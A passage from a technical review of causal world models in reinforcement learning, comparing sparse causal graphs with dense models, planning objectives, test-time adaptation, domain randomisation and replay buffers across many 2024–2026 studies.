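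*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* builds on this design. Its example is a door that opens when pushed, but only if it is unlocked. A "meta-causal graph" consists of several local graphs and a rule that assigns each state to one of them. Only the graph for unlocked doors has an arrow from pushing to opening. The theory behind the method assumes that a single graph fitted to data from all the situations will contain every arrow that exists in any of them. The global graph of ten billiard balls is nearly complete for the same reason.

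The method also has the agent experiment to find the arrows. The agent receives a reward for reaching states where the model's estimate of which arrows exist is uncertain. It then sets a variable to a chosen value and checks whether the prediction for another changes. The researchers tested the method in a version of the chemical environment where the state determines which of two graphs applies. One graph connects everything, and the other is a sparse fork or chain. The table shows prediction accuracy when two of the objects had corrupted values.

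| Method | Type of graph | Fork | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-causal graph | Local, from a codebook | 63.2% | 52.0% |
| FCDL | Local, from a codebook | 57.8% | 50.7% |
| CDL | One global graph | 35.6% | 34.9% |
| Graph neural network | Dense | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Single large network | Dense | 31.1% | 28.7% |

CDL, Wang and colleagues' method, was almost perfectly accurate in the original chemical environment, where one sparse graph held in every state. Here the true global graph is complete, and CDL did little better than the dense models. The two methods with local graphs, FCDL and the meta-causal graph, were clearly more accurate. The meta-causal graph's lead over FCDL is much less certain, because in the fork version the results of the eight runs varied by about 14 percentage points for the meta-causal graph and 10 for FCDL. The agent's experiments may matter more in some environments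 than in others. A version without part of the experimental procedure scored only 48.3% with the fork, but 50.4% with the chain.

In tests with codebooks of 2 to 16 entries, accuracy fell markedly when there were fewer entries than true graphs. Extra entries did little harm, since several of them came to represent similar graphs. But even sixteen entries would be too few for a billiard table with ten balls. If at most one collision happens at a time, the table needs 46 graphs, one for each of the 45 pairs and one for no collision. SPARTAN can represent all of these graphs without listing them, because it determines separately whether each pair interacts.

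*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* acknowledges that agents outside a simulator can intervene only a limited amount and may be unable to reach some states. For example, a robot that can never unlock a door cannot learn the causal graph that applies when the door is unlocked.

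## Does a better causal model lead to better plans?

A planner uses a world model only to compare candidate actions, so a more accurate model helps only if it changes which action the planner chooses. Causal structure can do this, for example by removing a spurious dependence that makes a useless action look good. But several recent experiments found only a weak link between how well a model predicts and how well an agent plans with it. Even without a causal graph, dense models that keep learning while the agent acts can regain some of the performance they lose in a changed environment.

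### Why accurate predictions can still give bad plans

Errors build up during a rollout because each prediction is the input for the next. Suppose every step adds an error of 1 millimetre and multiplies the existing error by L. After H steps, the total is

(Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1) millimetres.

After ten steps, this is 26 millimetres if L = 1.2, as might happen when objects keep colliding, but 4.5 millimetres if L = 0.8, as might happen when friction damps every difference. The error of a single step therefore poorly predicts the error at the end of a long plan.

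*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of LeWorldModel (LeWM), a dense world model that works from images, on a task of moving between two rooms. When the goal was 25 steps away, success rose from 78% to 84% to 94% as the one-step error fell. But when the goal was 100 steps away, the version with the largest one-step error planned best. The versions also received different numbers of past images, so accuracy may not be the only cause of the differences in success.

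*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traces the failures on distant goals to the planner's objective, the score that the search minimises, and concludes that the model needed no change. Compounding errors do not seem to explain these failures. An objective can lead to a bad plan even if every prediction is perfect. For instance, if the score is based on distance to the goal, a plan that ends against a wall may score better than one that starts a detour through the door.

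A search also favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose one plan would leave the puck 5 centimetres from the goal, and the model predicts this correctly. All the other candidates would leave it 20 centimetres away, but the model's predictions for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 6 centimetres. With 10 such candidates, the lowest predicted distance among them will typically be about 11 centimetres, so the planner still picks the good plan. With 300, it will typically be about 3 centimetres, so the planner picks a plan that would actually leave the puck 20 centimetres away.

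*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether longer searches produce better plans by running a search on dense world models and executing the current plan after every round. In one two-room task, success without replanning peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14–68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The predictions for failed plans looked much like those for successful ones. A small network that infers actions from the predicted states partly fixed the problem. Penalising plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones raised success from 39% to 76% without changing the world model.

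A model that is useful for judging ordinary plans can be useless for judging plans produced by a long search. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CriticJEPA* with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The model picked the best of eight recorded action sequences 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When the eight plans came from long searches, it picked the best one only 12% of the time.

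A spurious dependence can also lead the search to a bad plan. If a model has learned that mugs make pucks slide further, the plan with the lowest predicted cost may begin with fetching the mug. A causal model without that arrow would predict no benefit from fetching it. But neither study compared sparse models with dense ones, and a mechanism with the right parents can still predict overly good results for pushes that were rare in training.

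Other errors do no harm because they do not affect the choice of action. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 state variables are relevant to this task, and the other six are distractions. The researchers added noise to a perfect model and used the noisy versions for planning. Two of these had total errors within 1% of each other, but the agent succeeded 97% of the time when the noise was in the distractions and 37% when most of it was in the relevant variables. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant variables.

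The second figure comes mostly from models with artificial noise. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven models trained from data by planning success. One, trained only on the relevant variables, had the lowest error on them, but planning with it succeeded just 4% of the time. The researchers attribute this to simulated states that drifted away from the training data. They trained a separate model on purely random behaviour, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key after a pickup, so the planner never found a way through the door.

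This limits how much zero-shot robustness helps a planner. A causal model's correct predictions about the mug do not help a robot that has to move the padded puck, because the plan depends on the one mechanism that has changed.

### Planning without knowing what has changed

A robot that suspects a pad can plan for both possibilities. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan work out the theory of such planning. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of planning when the agent cannot observe the whole state. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. In a causal POMDP, the belief b covers every combination of a state s and an intervention σ, where one possible σ is that nothing has changed. After action a and observation o′, the new belief is

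b′(s′, σ) = O(s′, o′) / P(o′ | a, b) × Σₛ b(s, σ) ∏ᵢ Tᵢ(sᵢ′ | Pa(sᵢ′); σ).

The product is the causal factorisation of the transition function, in which σ changes only the terms for the mechanisms it affects. O is 1 if the state s′ fits the observation and 0 otherwise. Dividing by P(o′ | a, b), the probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs sum to one.

Suppose a robot has one scored push to get a puck into a target area. It can see where the puck is and is unsure only whether the puck has a pad, which it considers 30% likely. Before the scored push, it may make one unscored test push and put the puck back. The puck crosses a certain line on 80% of test pushes if it has no pad and on 10% if it has one.

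If the puck stops short of the line, the probability of a pad rises to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%.

If it crosses the line, the probability falls to 5%. The robot can then choose between a soft push, which suits an ordinary puck, and a firm push, which suits a padded one. The table gives the chance of success for three plans.

| Plan | No pad | Pad |
|---|---|---|
| Push softly at once | 90% | 10% |
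| Push firmly at once | 20% | 80% |
| Test, then push firmly if the puck stopped short and softly if not | 76% | 73% |

The last row is calculated from the other numbers. Without a pad, for example, the success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. If p is the probability of a pad, the three plans succeed with probability 0.90 − 0.80p, 0.20 + 0.60p and 0.76 − 0.03p. At p = 0.3, the soft push succeeds 66% of the time and the plan with the test 75%. Testing is the best plan whenever p is between 18% and 89%. Outside that range, the robot is sure enough about the pad that the test result is more likely to mislead it than to help.

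The same reasoning lets a planner work out which of several mechanisms has changed. If a short slide could result from either more friction or a weaker arm, a causal POMDP planner will push the block to find out, provided that the information is worth the extra action. AdaRL's policy, by comparison, takes a single estimate of the change factor as input, without a measure of its uncertainty.

The value of each plan in the example is a straight line when plotted against p. The best achievable value at each p is the highest of the three lines, so its graph is made of straight pieces and never bends downwards. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the best value has this shape, called piecewise linear and convex, for any fixed number of steps. The proof works backwards from the last step. The belief update divides by the probability of the observation, but the expected value multiplies by the same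 probability, so the two cancel and the value of every plan remains linear in the belief.

A planner can store one list of numbers, called an α-vector, for each useful plan instead of a separate value for each of the infinitely many possible beliefs. Many existing POMDP algorithms do this, but it may not work under more general kinds of ambiguity about the dynamics.

The number of lines can still grow quickly. With two actions and two possible observations, there can be 2 lines for the last step, then 8, 128 and 32,768 as the planner plans one, two and three steps further ahead. The planner can discard any line that is never the highest at any point.

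The result depends little on causality. If the list of possible interventions is finite, one can treat each pair of state and intervention as a single hidden state, and a 1973 theorem about ordinary POMDPs then gives the same shape. A dense model with the same list of possible changes would work too, but causal structure helps keep the list short. With ten mechanisms that each have four possible altered versions, there are 41 possibilities if at most one mechanism changes, compared with about 9.8 million if any combination can change.

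Ceriscioli and Mohan assume the agent already knows the causal graph and how each intervention would alter the dynamics. They report no experiments, so it is unknown how well the approach works with a learned model.

### CausalNav and the value of an accurate graph

In *CausalNav*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tried to measure directly whether a more accurate causal graph leads to better control. CausalNav combines an ordinary trained controller with a planner that uses a learned causal graph. For each possible action, the planner simulates three simple patterns over eight steps, then uses the results to adjust the controller's preferences among actions.

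The main test was the pole-balancing task CartPole. The researchers trained ten copies from different random seeds, then tested them in the original environment and in one with the pole's length and mass multiplied by 1.5. The learned graphs were moderately accurate. On average, 53% of their arrows were correct, and they contained 70% of the true arrows. The average F1 score was 0.59, where F1 combines these two measures and equals 1 for a perfect graph.

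Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of the causal planner for each seed by subtracting the score of SOMBRL, a controller without the planner, from CausalNav's score. This benefit did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the graph in either the original environment (−0.15) or the changed one (−0.18). They conclude that the model's accuracy did not predict its usefulness for control.

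However, the test could hardly have shown a benefit from planning. CausalNav accepts the planner's advice only if the planner and the controller prefer the same action, so the advice only strengthens a preference that was already the strongest. Since the agent always took its most preferred action in the tests, the planner never changed what it did. Zhang and colleagues prove this property and present it as a safeguard. They attribute any difference from SOMBRL to CausalNav's controller, which averages three networks, whereas SOMBRL has one. The correlation therefore relates the graph's accuracy to a difference that the planner did not cause.

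Even without this problem, ten seeds would be too few. A correlation of −0.15 from ten cases is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.5, so a fairly strong benefit would be easy to miss. Scores in the changed environment also varied widely between seeds, from 176 to the maximum of 500.

The planner did change the agent's behaviour in one preliminary run, on a task of swinging a pendulum upright. It lowered the score by 54 points from about −1,278 in the original environment, and by 34 points from about −1,235 in a changed one. But swinging up a pendulum takes a carefully timed sequence of pushes, and the planner considered only three simple patterns per action, so it might have failed even with a perfect causal model. A fair test would need both a planner that can override the controller and graphs of deliberately varied quality, as in the large controlled study covered in the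 next section.

### How dense models fail under mild shifts

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) present a software platform for testing world models in altered environments. As a case study, they tested three dense world models that plan from images (LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM) on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The table shows how often planning succeeded when one feature of the scene changed.

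| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the block | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Size of the agent | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Size of the block | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

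Changing the background colour hurt the performance of LeWM and PLDM more than changing the block's shape, even though only the shape affects how the block moves. Even with nothing changed, the success rates were well below the 94%, 78% and 92% that the three models reached in the study's main Push-T benchmark, so the starting conditions here were probably harder.

A low prediction error did not reliably mean that a plan would work. Maes and colleagues ran LeWM and PLDM in four settings, from familiar expert recordings to random behaviour with every feature varied, with 256 trajectories in each. Prediction errors were larger in less familiar settings, but within each setting, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

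The results show that these models are fragile, but they don't show that a causal graph would make them more robust. Most of the changes affect appearance, and a causal transition model receives the same unfamiliar input from the encoder as a dense one. The table covers only changes in colour, size and shape, although the platform can also vary friction and mass, which would be more relevant.

### Adapting a dense model during the task

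A dense model can also adapt while the agent is working on a task. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) adds a model update to the usual planning loop. After the agent carries out the first part of its plan and observes the result, it adjusts some of the model's weights to reduce the prediction error on its five most recent observations. It then plans again with the updated model. A single gradient step per round is enough to help.

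With this method, the model learns only about actions the agent takes, so its errors about other actions can persist. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a firm push will send a padded puck off the table. The robot will make only soft pushes, and the model will learn to predict those perfectly, but it will never get the data that would correct its prediction about firm ones.

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this with optimistic test-time adaptation (OpTTA), which adjusts the model to minimise

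L_pred + α L_plan.

The first term is the prediction error on recent observations. The second is the average predicted distance from the goal over the action sequences that the planner has just evaluated. The actions stay fixed in this step, so the second term can only be reduced by changing the model to predict that those actions lead closer to the goal. The weight α starts at zero and grows with each round of planning.

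An optimistic model leads the agent to try actions it would otherwise avoid. These actions either reach the goal or produce new observations that correct the model. Tian and colleagues found that optimism can be harmful, but their agent executed a whole plan without stopping to learn from the results.

Mete and colleagues compared OpTTA with prediction-only adaptation and with a frozen model. When the two methods adapted only the part of the model that predicts the next state, OpTTA raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points over the frozen model, and prediction-only adaptation raised it by 6.9. When they also adapted the encoder, the gains were 13.5 and 7.5 points. The table shows some of the results without encoder adaptation.

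| Change | Frozen model | Prediction-only | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images, reaching with an arm | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| Corrupted images, moving between rooms | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| New colours, pushing a block | 38.1% | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| New block shapes | 34.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Lower mass or higher damping, maze | 85.6% | 87.6% | 89.2% |

OpTTA's error in predicting the agent's own observations was not consistently lower, so better prediction of those observations does not explain its advantage. In two tests with darkened images, Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the second term, which makes the model pessimistic. Success then fell below that of prediction-only adaptation, from 44.7% to 32.7% in one test and from 70.7% to 60.7% in the other. However, both forms of adaptation made the agent worse at moving between rooms, and the researchers do not know why.

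The last row matters most for causal world models, because mass and damping are part of the dynamics. OpTTA's gains there were small, from 90.8% to 93.6% with a lower mass and from 80.4% to 84.8% with higher damping. The frozen model left little room for improvement. In the original AdaJEPA tests, cutting the mass to a fifth lowered a frozen model's success rate only from 84% to 82%, and multiplying the damping by 20 lowered it to 76%. Wang, Bounou and colleagues suggest that the model may infer the new dynamics from the three past images it receives.

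The task may also be easy to complete despite prediction errors. A lighter agent moves faster through a maze, but the route to the goal is the same, so many prediction errors don't change which direction the agent chooses. Frequent replanning also helps. If each push of the padded puck covers only half of the remaining distance, one push leaves the puck well short of the goal, but five pushes cover 97% of the way. A test that allows up to 30 rounds of planning, as Mete and colleagues' does, can therefore hide a large error in the model.

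Neither team compared its method with a causal model. A causal model's main advantage is that it can relearn one mechanism without changing the others. This would have helped little in these tests, because both methods restore the original weights after every task, so any damage to other predictions lasts only until the task ends. A robot that must keep what it has learned about the padded puck, and then move the mug, would benefit more from separate mechanisms.

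## Do the gains come from the causal structure or from the training data?

A model can avoid a spurious dependence if its graph leaves out the misleading input or if its training data show that the input makes no difference. Pitis and colleagues' recombined records helped in the second way, since even a dense model could learn from them that mugs don't make pucks slide further. Many causal methods change both the data and the model, so it is easy to credit the graph with a gain that came from the data. In July 2026, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell tried to separate the two effects in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, training 1,240 models on tasks with several agents.

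### How random actions break misleading correlations

Recordings of skilled agents are misleading because the agents coordinate. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose model learns to accelerate when the car in the next lane moves, although both drivers are responding to the same green light. Their remedy is to make each agent take a random action with probability σ while they collect the data:

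P(action | state) = (1 − σ) × P_expert(action | state) + σ × P_random(action).

Suppose two robots share a plan in which both push half the time and both rest the other half, but only the first robot can reach the puck. If they always follow the plan, they always act alike, so it's impossible to tell from the recordings whose push moves the puck. If each robot independently ignores the plan with probability σ = 25% and chooses at random instead, they act differently in 22% of the recorded moments, rising to 37.5% at σ = 50%. In those moments the puck moves only when the first robot pushes, and a dense model can learn this as well as a sparse one.

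This takes much more data when many agents act at once. To see every combination of actions, the learner may need all n agents to deviate together, which happens with probability σⁿ if each deviates with probability σ. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the error in judging a new policy shrinks as 1/√(Nσⁿ) for N recorded transitions, apart from a fixed error due to the network. At σ = 0.25, ignoring constants, reaching the same error with four agents takes 64 times as much data as with one.

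### Better graphs and better predictions

The study used three tasks. In Two-Door, two agents in a grid world have to open a red door and then a blue one. In Navigation, agents have to reach their goals without colliding. In Give-Way, two agents in a narrow corridor have to use a recess to pass each other. Of the six types of model, one was an ordinary dense network, and the other five received a causal graph estimated from the recordings with statistical tests. In the main test of transfer, the models had to predict the movements of agents that followed an adversarial policy, far from anything in the demonstrations.

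More random actions in the training data led to more accurate graphs in all three tasks. They also led to better predictions, with errors up to 100 times smaller in Navigation. Comparing like with like (the same task and type of model), the researchers found these correlations:

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Graph error and prediction error | +0.59 |
| The same, for the dense model alone | +0.69 |
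| Amount of randomness and graph error | −0.75 |
| Amount of randomness and prediction error | −0.48 |
| Graph error and prediction error, at equal randomness | −0.01 |

The first row is weak evidence that accurate graphs improve predictions, because the dense model's errors followed the graph's accuracy just as closely even though it never received a graph. Random actions probably make the graph easier to estimate and, separately, make every model predict better.

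The numbers do not fit this account perfectly. If graph error and prediction error were related only through a common cause, correlations of −0.75 and −0.48 with that cause would produce a correlation of about 0.36 between the two errors, but the reported correlation is 0.59. Ghosh and colleagues may have calculated the figures on different groups of runs. The result for the dense model is stronger evidence because it does not depend on this calculation.

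In the direct comparison, no model with a graph was significantly more accurate overall than the dense model, and a version with a memory was less accurate. But when almost all the training actions were random, the main causal model's error in Navigation and Give-Way was about a tenth of the dense model's.

The main causal model also used its graph in a weak form. It gave each input a single weight between 0 and 1, based on that input's most significant arrow, and applied these weights as a mask to all its predictions. This mask can remove a clock that affects nothing, but it cannot remove the mug from the prediction for the puck, because the model needs the mug's position to predict the mug. In Two-Door, the mask kept 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs, however random the training data were. The null result is therefore weak evidence about models such as CDL, in which every variable has its own list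 of parents.

### Where the graph helped

The researchers then altered the environments without retraining the models. The table shows the causal model's error divided by the dense model's, so a number below 1 means the causal model had the lower error.

| Change to Two-Door | What the agents see | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Longer room | Part of the room | 0.53 |
| Walls that lead to the opposite side | Part of the room | 1.03 |
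| Walls that lead to the opposite side | Everything | 0.98 |
| Doors in a combination that never occurs in the task | Both settings | 0.007, for the agents' own states only |

In the longer room, the causal model did better in 87% of paired comparisons when the agents saw only part of the room. When they saw everything, the mask removed useful inputs and made predictions worse. The causal model's advantage was larger in places the models knew from training (0.49) than in places they had never seen (0.84), so the graph did not mainly help with extrapolation.

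The doors produced the largest effect. The blue door was open and the red one closed, although the task requires opening the red door first. All the models predicted the doors badly, but in the dense model the strange door readings also affected the predictions for the agents. Its error on the agents was 2.37, compared with 0.03 for the causal model. CDL showed the same benefit when irrelevant variables took extreme values.

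The change to the walls is the closest match to the rubber pad. An agent that walked into a wall reappeared on the other side of the room, so the rule for movement had changed while the doors and the floor plan had not. The graph made no significant difference. It specifies which inputs a prediction may use, which doesn't help when the old rule for combining them is wrong. None of the models received data from the altered room, so the test measured zero-shot robustness and does not show whether a sparse model would have relearned the rule faster.

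Ghosh and colleagues also report that a corrupted graph was worse than no graph, and that the damage was greater for models trained on more random actions. Their most detailed figures on wrong graphs come from a separate experiment with tic-tac-toe. In some of the models, a separate network predicted each square of the next board, using only the inputs its mask allowed. Masks estimated from games with random moves worked as well as the true mask. Masks with the same number of arrows in random places did worse in every run, and after a million training games their errors were 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as those with the true mask. These ratios don't show how a wrong mask compares with no mask.

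Tic-tac-toe also provided the clearest example of a causal graph giving a benefit that varied data could not. The researchers tested the models on illegal games, in which a player moved twice in a row or O moved first. Players had always taken turns in the training games, even when their moves were random, so a model could learn to associate the player with the board position. Models with the mask predicted illegal moves as accurately as unfamiliar legal ones. Without the mask, accuracy on illegal moves was low, and it fell further when the training moves were more random.

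The difference also affected planning in this game. When O moved first, the dense model's simulated games departed from the real rules within a few moves, and looking further ahead did not improve the choice of move. With the causal model, the choices were nearly as good as with the true rules. When the researchers then changed the physics so that marks fell down the board, every model failed about equally, including one with the true graph of the original game.

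### Is varied experience enough?

The rival explanation is that a dense model doesn't need a graph if its training data are varied enough. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, every game is the same if both players always follow the expert strategy, so the data contain at most 10 of the 5,478 boards that can occur. Random moves add new boards to the data, but they also add different moves on the same board.

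To separate these effects, the researchers built one dataset with the same boards as the random games but only expert moves. The data with random moves produced better predictions in every comparison. The researchers also built a dataset that varied the moves only on the few boards of the expert game. With the mask, a model trained on this dataset predicted most of the unfamiliar moves, although it had seen almost none of the boards. Seeing what different actions do in the same situation therefore helped more than seeing many situations.

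More randomness in the training data is not always better. Many of the test moves were single departures from expert play. A set of 112 games in which about 28% of moves were random contained 90% of these departures, whereas 100 completely random games contained only 32%. In Give-Way, agents that acted almost entirely at random likewise reached only 13% of the situations in which they had to coordinate, so the models learned little about passing in the corridor.

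### Domain randomisation

Random actions reveal the effects of actions, but they do not reveal what happens when friction changes. For that, roboticists vary the physics itself. In domain randomisation, each training run takes place in a simulator with randomly chosen properties ξ, such as mass and friction, and one controller π has to do well on average:

maximise over π: E_ξ[ reward of π in simulator ξ ].

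A single compromise across environments may still work poorly. Suppose half the simulated tables have a friction coefficient of 0.2 and half 0.4, and a robot has one push to send a puck 25 centimetres. Any push sends the puck twice as far on the slippery tables. The push with the smallest average squared error sends it 30 centimetres on the slippery tables and 15 on the others, so it misses the target on both. A controller with a memory can do better if it gets a second push, because it can tell from the first slide which kind of table it is on. In effect, it infers a change factor without a causal graph.

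*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, traces the progress of training in randomised simulations. In 2017 researchers randomised textures, lighting and camera positions, and a detector trained only on synthetic images located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later others randomised mass, friction, damping and delays, and a robot pushed real objects without further training. OpenAI widened the ranges as its controller improved, which led to a robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's cube in 2019. Randomising the dynamics was not enough for four-legged robots, and researchers first had to model the motors more accurately and then randomise only what remained uncertain.

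Researchers still routinely use the method. *SwingBot* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that swings by its arms. Its training varied the friction coefficient at its hooks between 0.4 and 2.3 and its body mass by up to 15% above or below normal. The stated purpose was to keep the controller from overfitting to one simulator setting. But the team turned off these variations for most of its evaluations, so those scores do not show how well the robot handles changed friction.

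*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found little benefit from randomisation during training. In simulation, controllers trained without it performed about as well as those trained with it, though their average speeds were slightly lower. Randomising the motors' response had no clear effect on real-world success. The training varied friction coefficients between 0.5 and 1.2 along with other properties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of friction.

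Huang and colleagues' CartPole tests give better evidence on this question. A single fixed model trained at several strengths of gravity did much worse at unfamiliar strengths than a dense model with a change factor, so training on varied gravity was not enough by itself. Adding the causal graph to the dense model brought a further, smaller improvement.

### Replacing outdated data after a local change

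A model can also fail after a change because it keeps training on data that are no longer true. The local change adaptation (LoCA) test examines this problem. Van Seijen and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and based it on experiments that neuroscientists use to find out whether a rodent plans with an internal model. They showed that MuZero, which does very well on Atari games, failed the test. Wan and colleagues found that PlaNet and DreamerV2 did not adapt either.

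The test depends on a one-way boundary around one target. After the reward at that target drops, the agent learns only from inside the boundary and cannot leave.

An agent can fail this test even with a simple table as its model. Wan and colleagues compared three such agents in a grid world. All three performed about equally well before the change, but only one adapted. Another updated its estimates of future reward only for its current state, so the change never affected its estimates for states outside the zone. The third used a model that predicted two steps ahead by assuming the agent would still behave as it had before. These are faults in planning and in the choice of prediction target, which a causal graph would not have fixed.

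For deep networks, the main obstacle was the replay buffer. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues proposed a fix in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. Once the neighbourhood of a new observation holds enough data, their buffer discards the oldest observation in that neighbourhood, whereas an ordinary full buffer discards its oldest observation overall. A network trained on early random exploration measures nearness by giving similar codes to states that are one action apart.

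With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler deep agent all came close to the best achievable reward after the change. With ordinary buffers, DreamerV2 again either overestimated the reduced reward or forgot the other target. In a task where the agent drives a car up a hill, the new buffer needed about 30,000 observations, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer.

So dense world models can recover from a local change without a causal graph. But the experiments changed only the reward in one place. A rubber pad changes how the puck slides everywhere on the table. If the robot practises in one corner, a local buffer replaces the old observations of the puck there but keeps the outdated ones from the rest of the table. It also throws away observations of the mug in that corner, although they are still correct.

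The version for PlaNet and DreamerV2 avoids part of this waste. When an observation becomes outdated, the buffer deletes only its reward and keeps the recorded movement for training the rest of the model. This works because the designers knew that the change affected the reward and not the dynamics, and they built that small piece of causal knowledge into the data handling instead of the network. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues add that if the dynamics changed, the method would also have to keep relearning which states are near each other.

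Later work has moved closer to changed dynamics. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) give different regions of the environment their own models and data. When an unusual reward appears, the agent identifies its region, clears the outdated data there and updates only that region's model. They report that this lets PlaNet, Dreamer and a simpler agent adapt. They also designed a harder version of LoCA in which the zone around the target becomes slippery and the agent slips 20% of the time.

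This remedy uses structure, but it divides the world by place, whereas a causal model divides it by mechanism. A regional model suits a wet patch of floor, but with the rubber pad, the agent would have to relearn the same fact in every region. The agent also detects changes from rewards, so it could miss a change in friction that did not produce an unusual reward.

Work from 2026 still focuses mainly on the stored data. *ARROW* (2026) combines a buffer of recent experience with one that holds a random sample of all experience so far. This protects old skills, but after a friction change the long-term buffer would still contain slides recorded under the old friction. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies changed dynamics directly and uses new experience to estimate whether older transitions are worth keeping.

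### Evidence from prediction without actions

The strongest challenge to causal predictors comes from research outside the field of control. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared predictors that used only features that plausibly cause the outcome with predictors that used every available feature. They tested them on 16 tasks with tabular data, in areas such as health, employment and education. In all 16 tasks, the predictors with every feature were more accurate in both the original population and the new one. Their accuracy also dropped no more between the two populations than that of the causal predictors.

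One reply is that the tables leave out important causes. *When Shift Happens* (2025) points to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the features and the outcome, and the distribution of that factor differs between populations. Features that do not cause the outcome can then help predict it because they carry information about the hidden factor. The skin cancer example of Kostin and colleagues shows that even a symptom whose distribution has changed can also improve the prediction when the shift is small.

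These results apply only partly to world models, because a world model's inputs cannot include effects of the state it predicts. Leaving out non-causes reduces accuracy only when a cause is hidden, like the unrecorded wax in the mug example. Causes are often hidden when the input comes from a camera.

Ghosh and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their graph helped most when the agents saw only part of the room. But a substitute for a hidden cause is useful only while its relation to that cause stays the same. Nastl and Hardt used real populations, and most of the differences between them may have left the useful correlations intact. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately altered their rooms to break what a model had learned from the original layout. Neither study changed a mechanism and then measured how quickly a predictor relearned it.

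### General-purpose agents

General-purpose AI models now learn the rules of unfamiliar environments without a built-in causal graph. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

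The gap between the setups seems to come mostly from memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. With these changes, the score of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. Neither setup gives the model the rules of the games or a causal graph.

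GPT-6 Astra also learned from little experience. At one setting in the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. This result weakens the case for building a causal graph into an agent by hand, at least for environments like these.

GPT-6 Astra's results in the games do not show that it manages without causal knowledge. ARC Prize found that it turned the games into compact symbolic models, with notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in which order. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote separate programs for a game with a maze, guards and patrols. It started with a program for navigation, then added others for combat and the patrols' movement, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. Together, these programs are close to a model made of separate mechanisms, except that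 the agent built it during the game. Richens and Everitt's theorem, that sufficiently robust agents must have learned a causal model, also suggests that the agent used causal knowledge, although a finite set of games does not meet the theorem's conditions.

This approach is also easier to apply in the games than in a robot's world, because the games' rules are deterministic and a single surprising outcome proves that a rule in the model is wrong. When a robot's puck stops 3 centimetres short, there may be a new pad underneath, or it may just be normal variation between slides.
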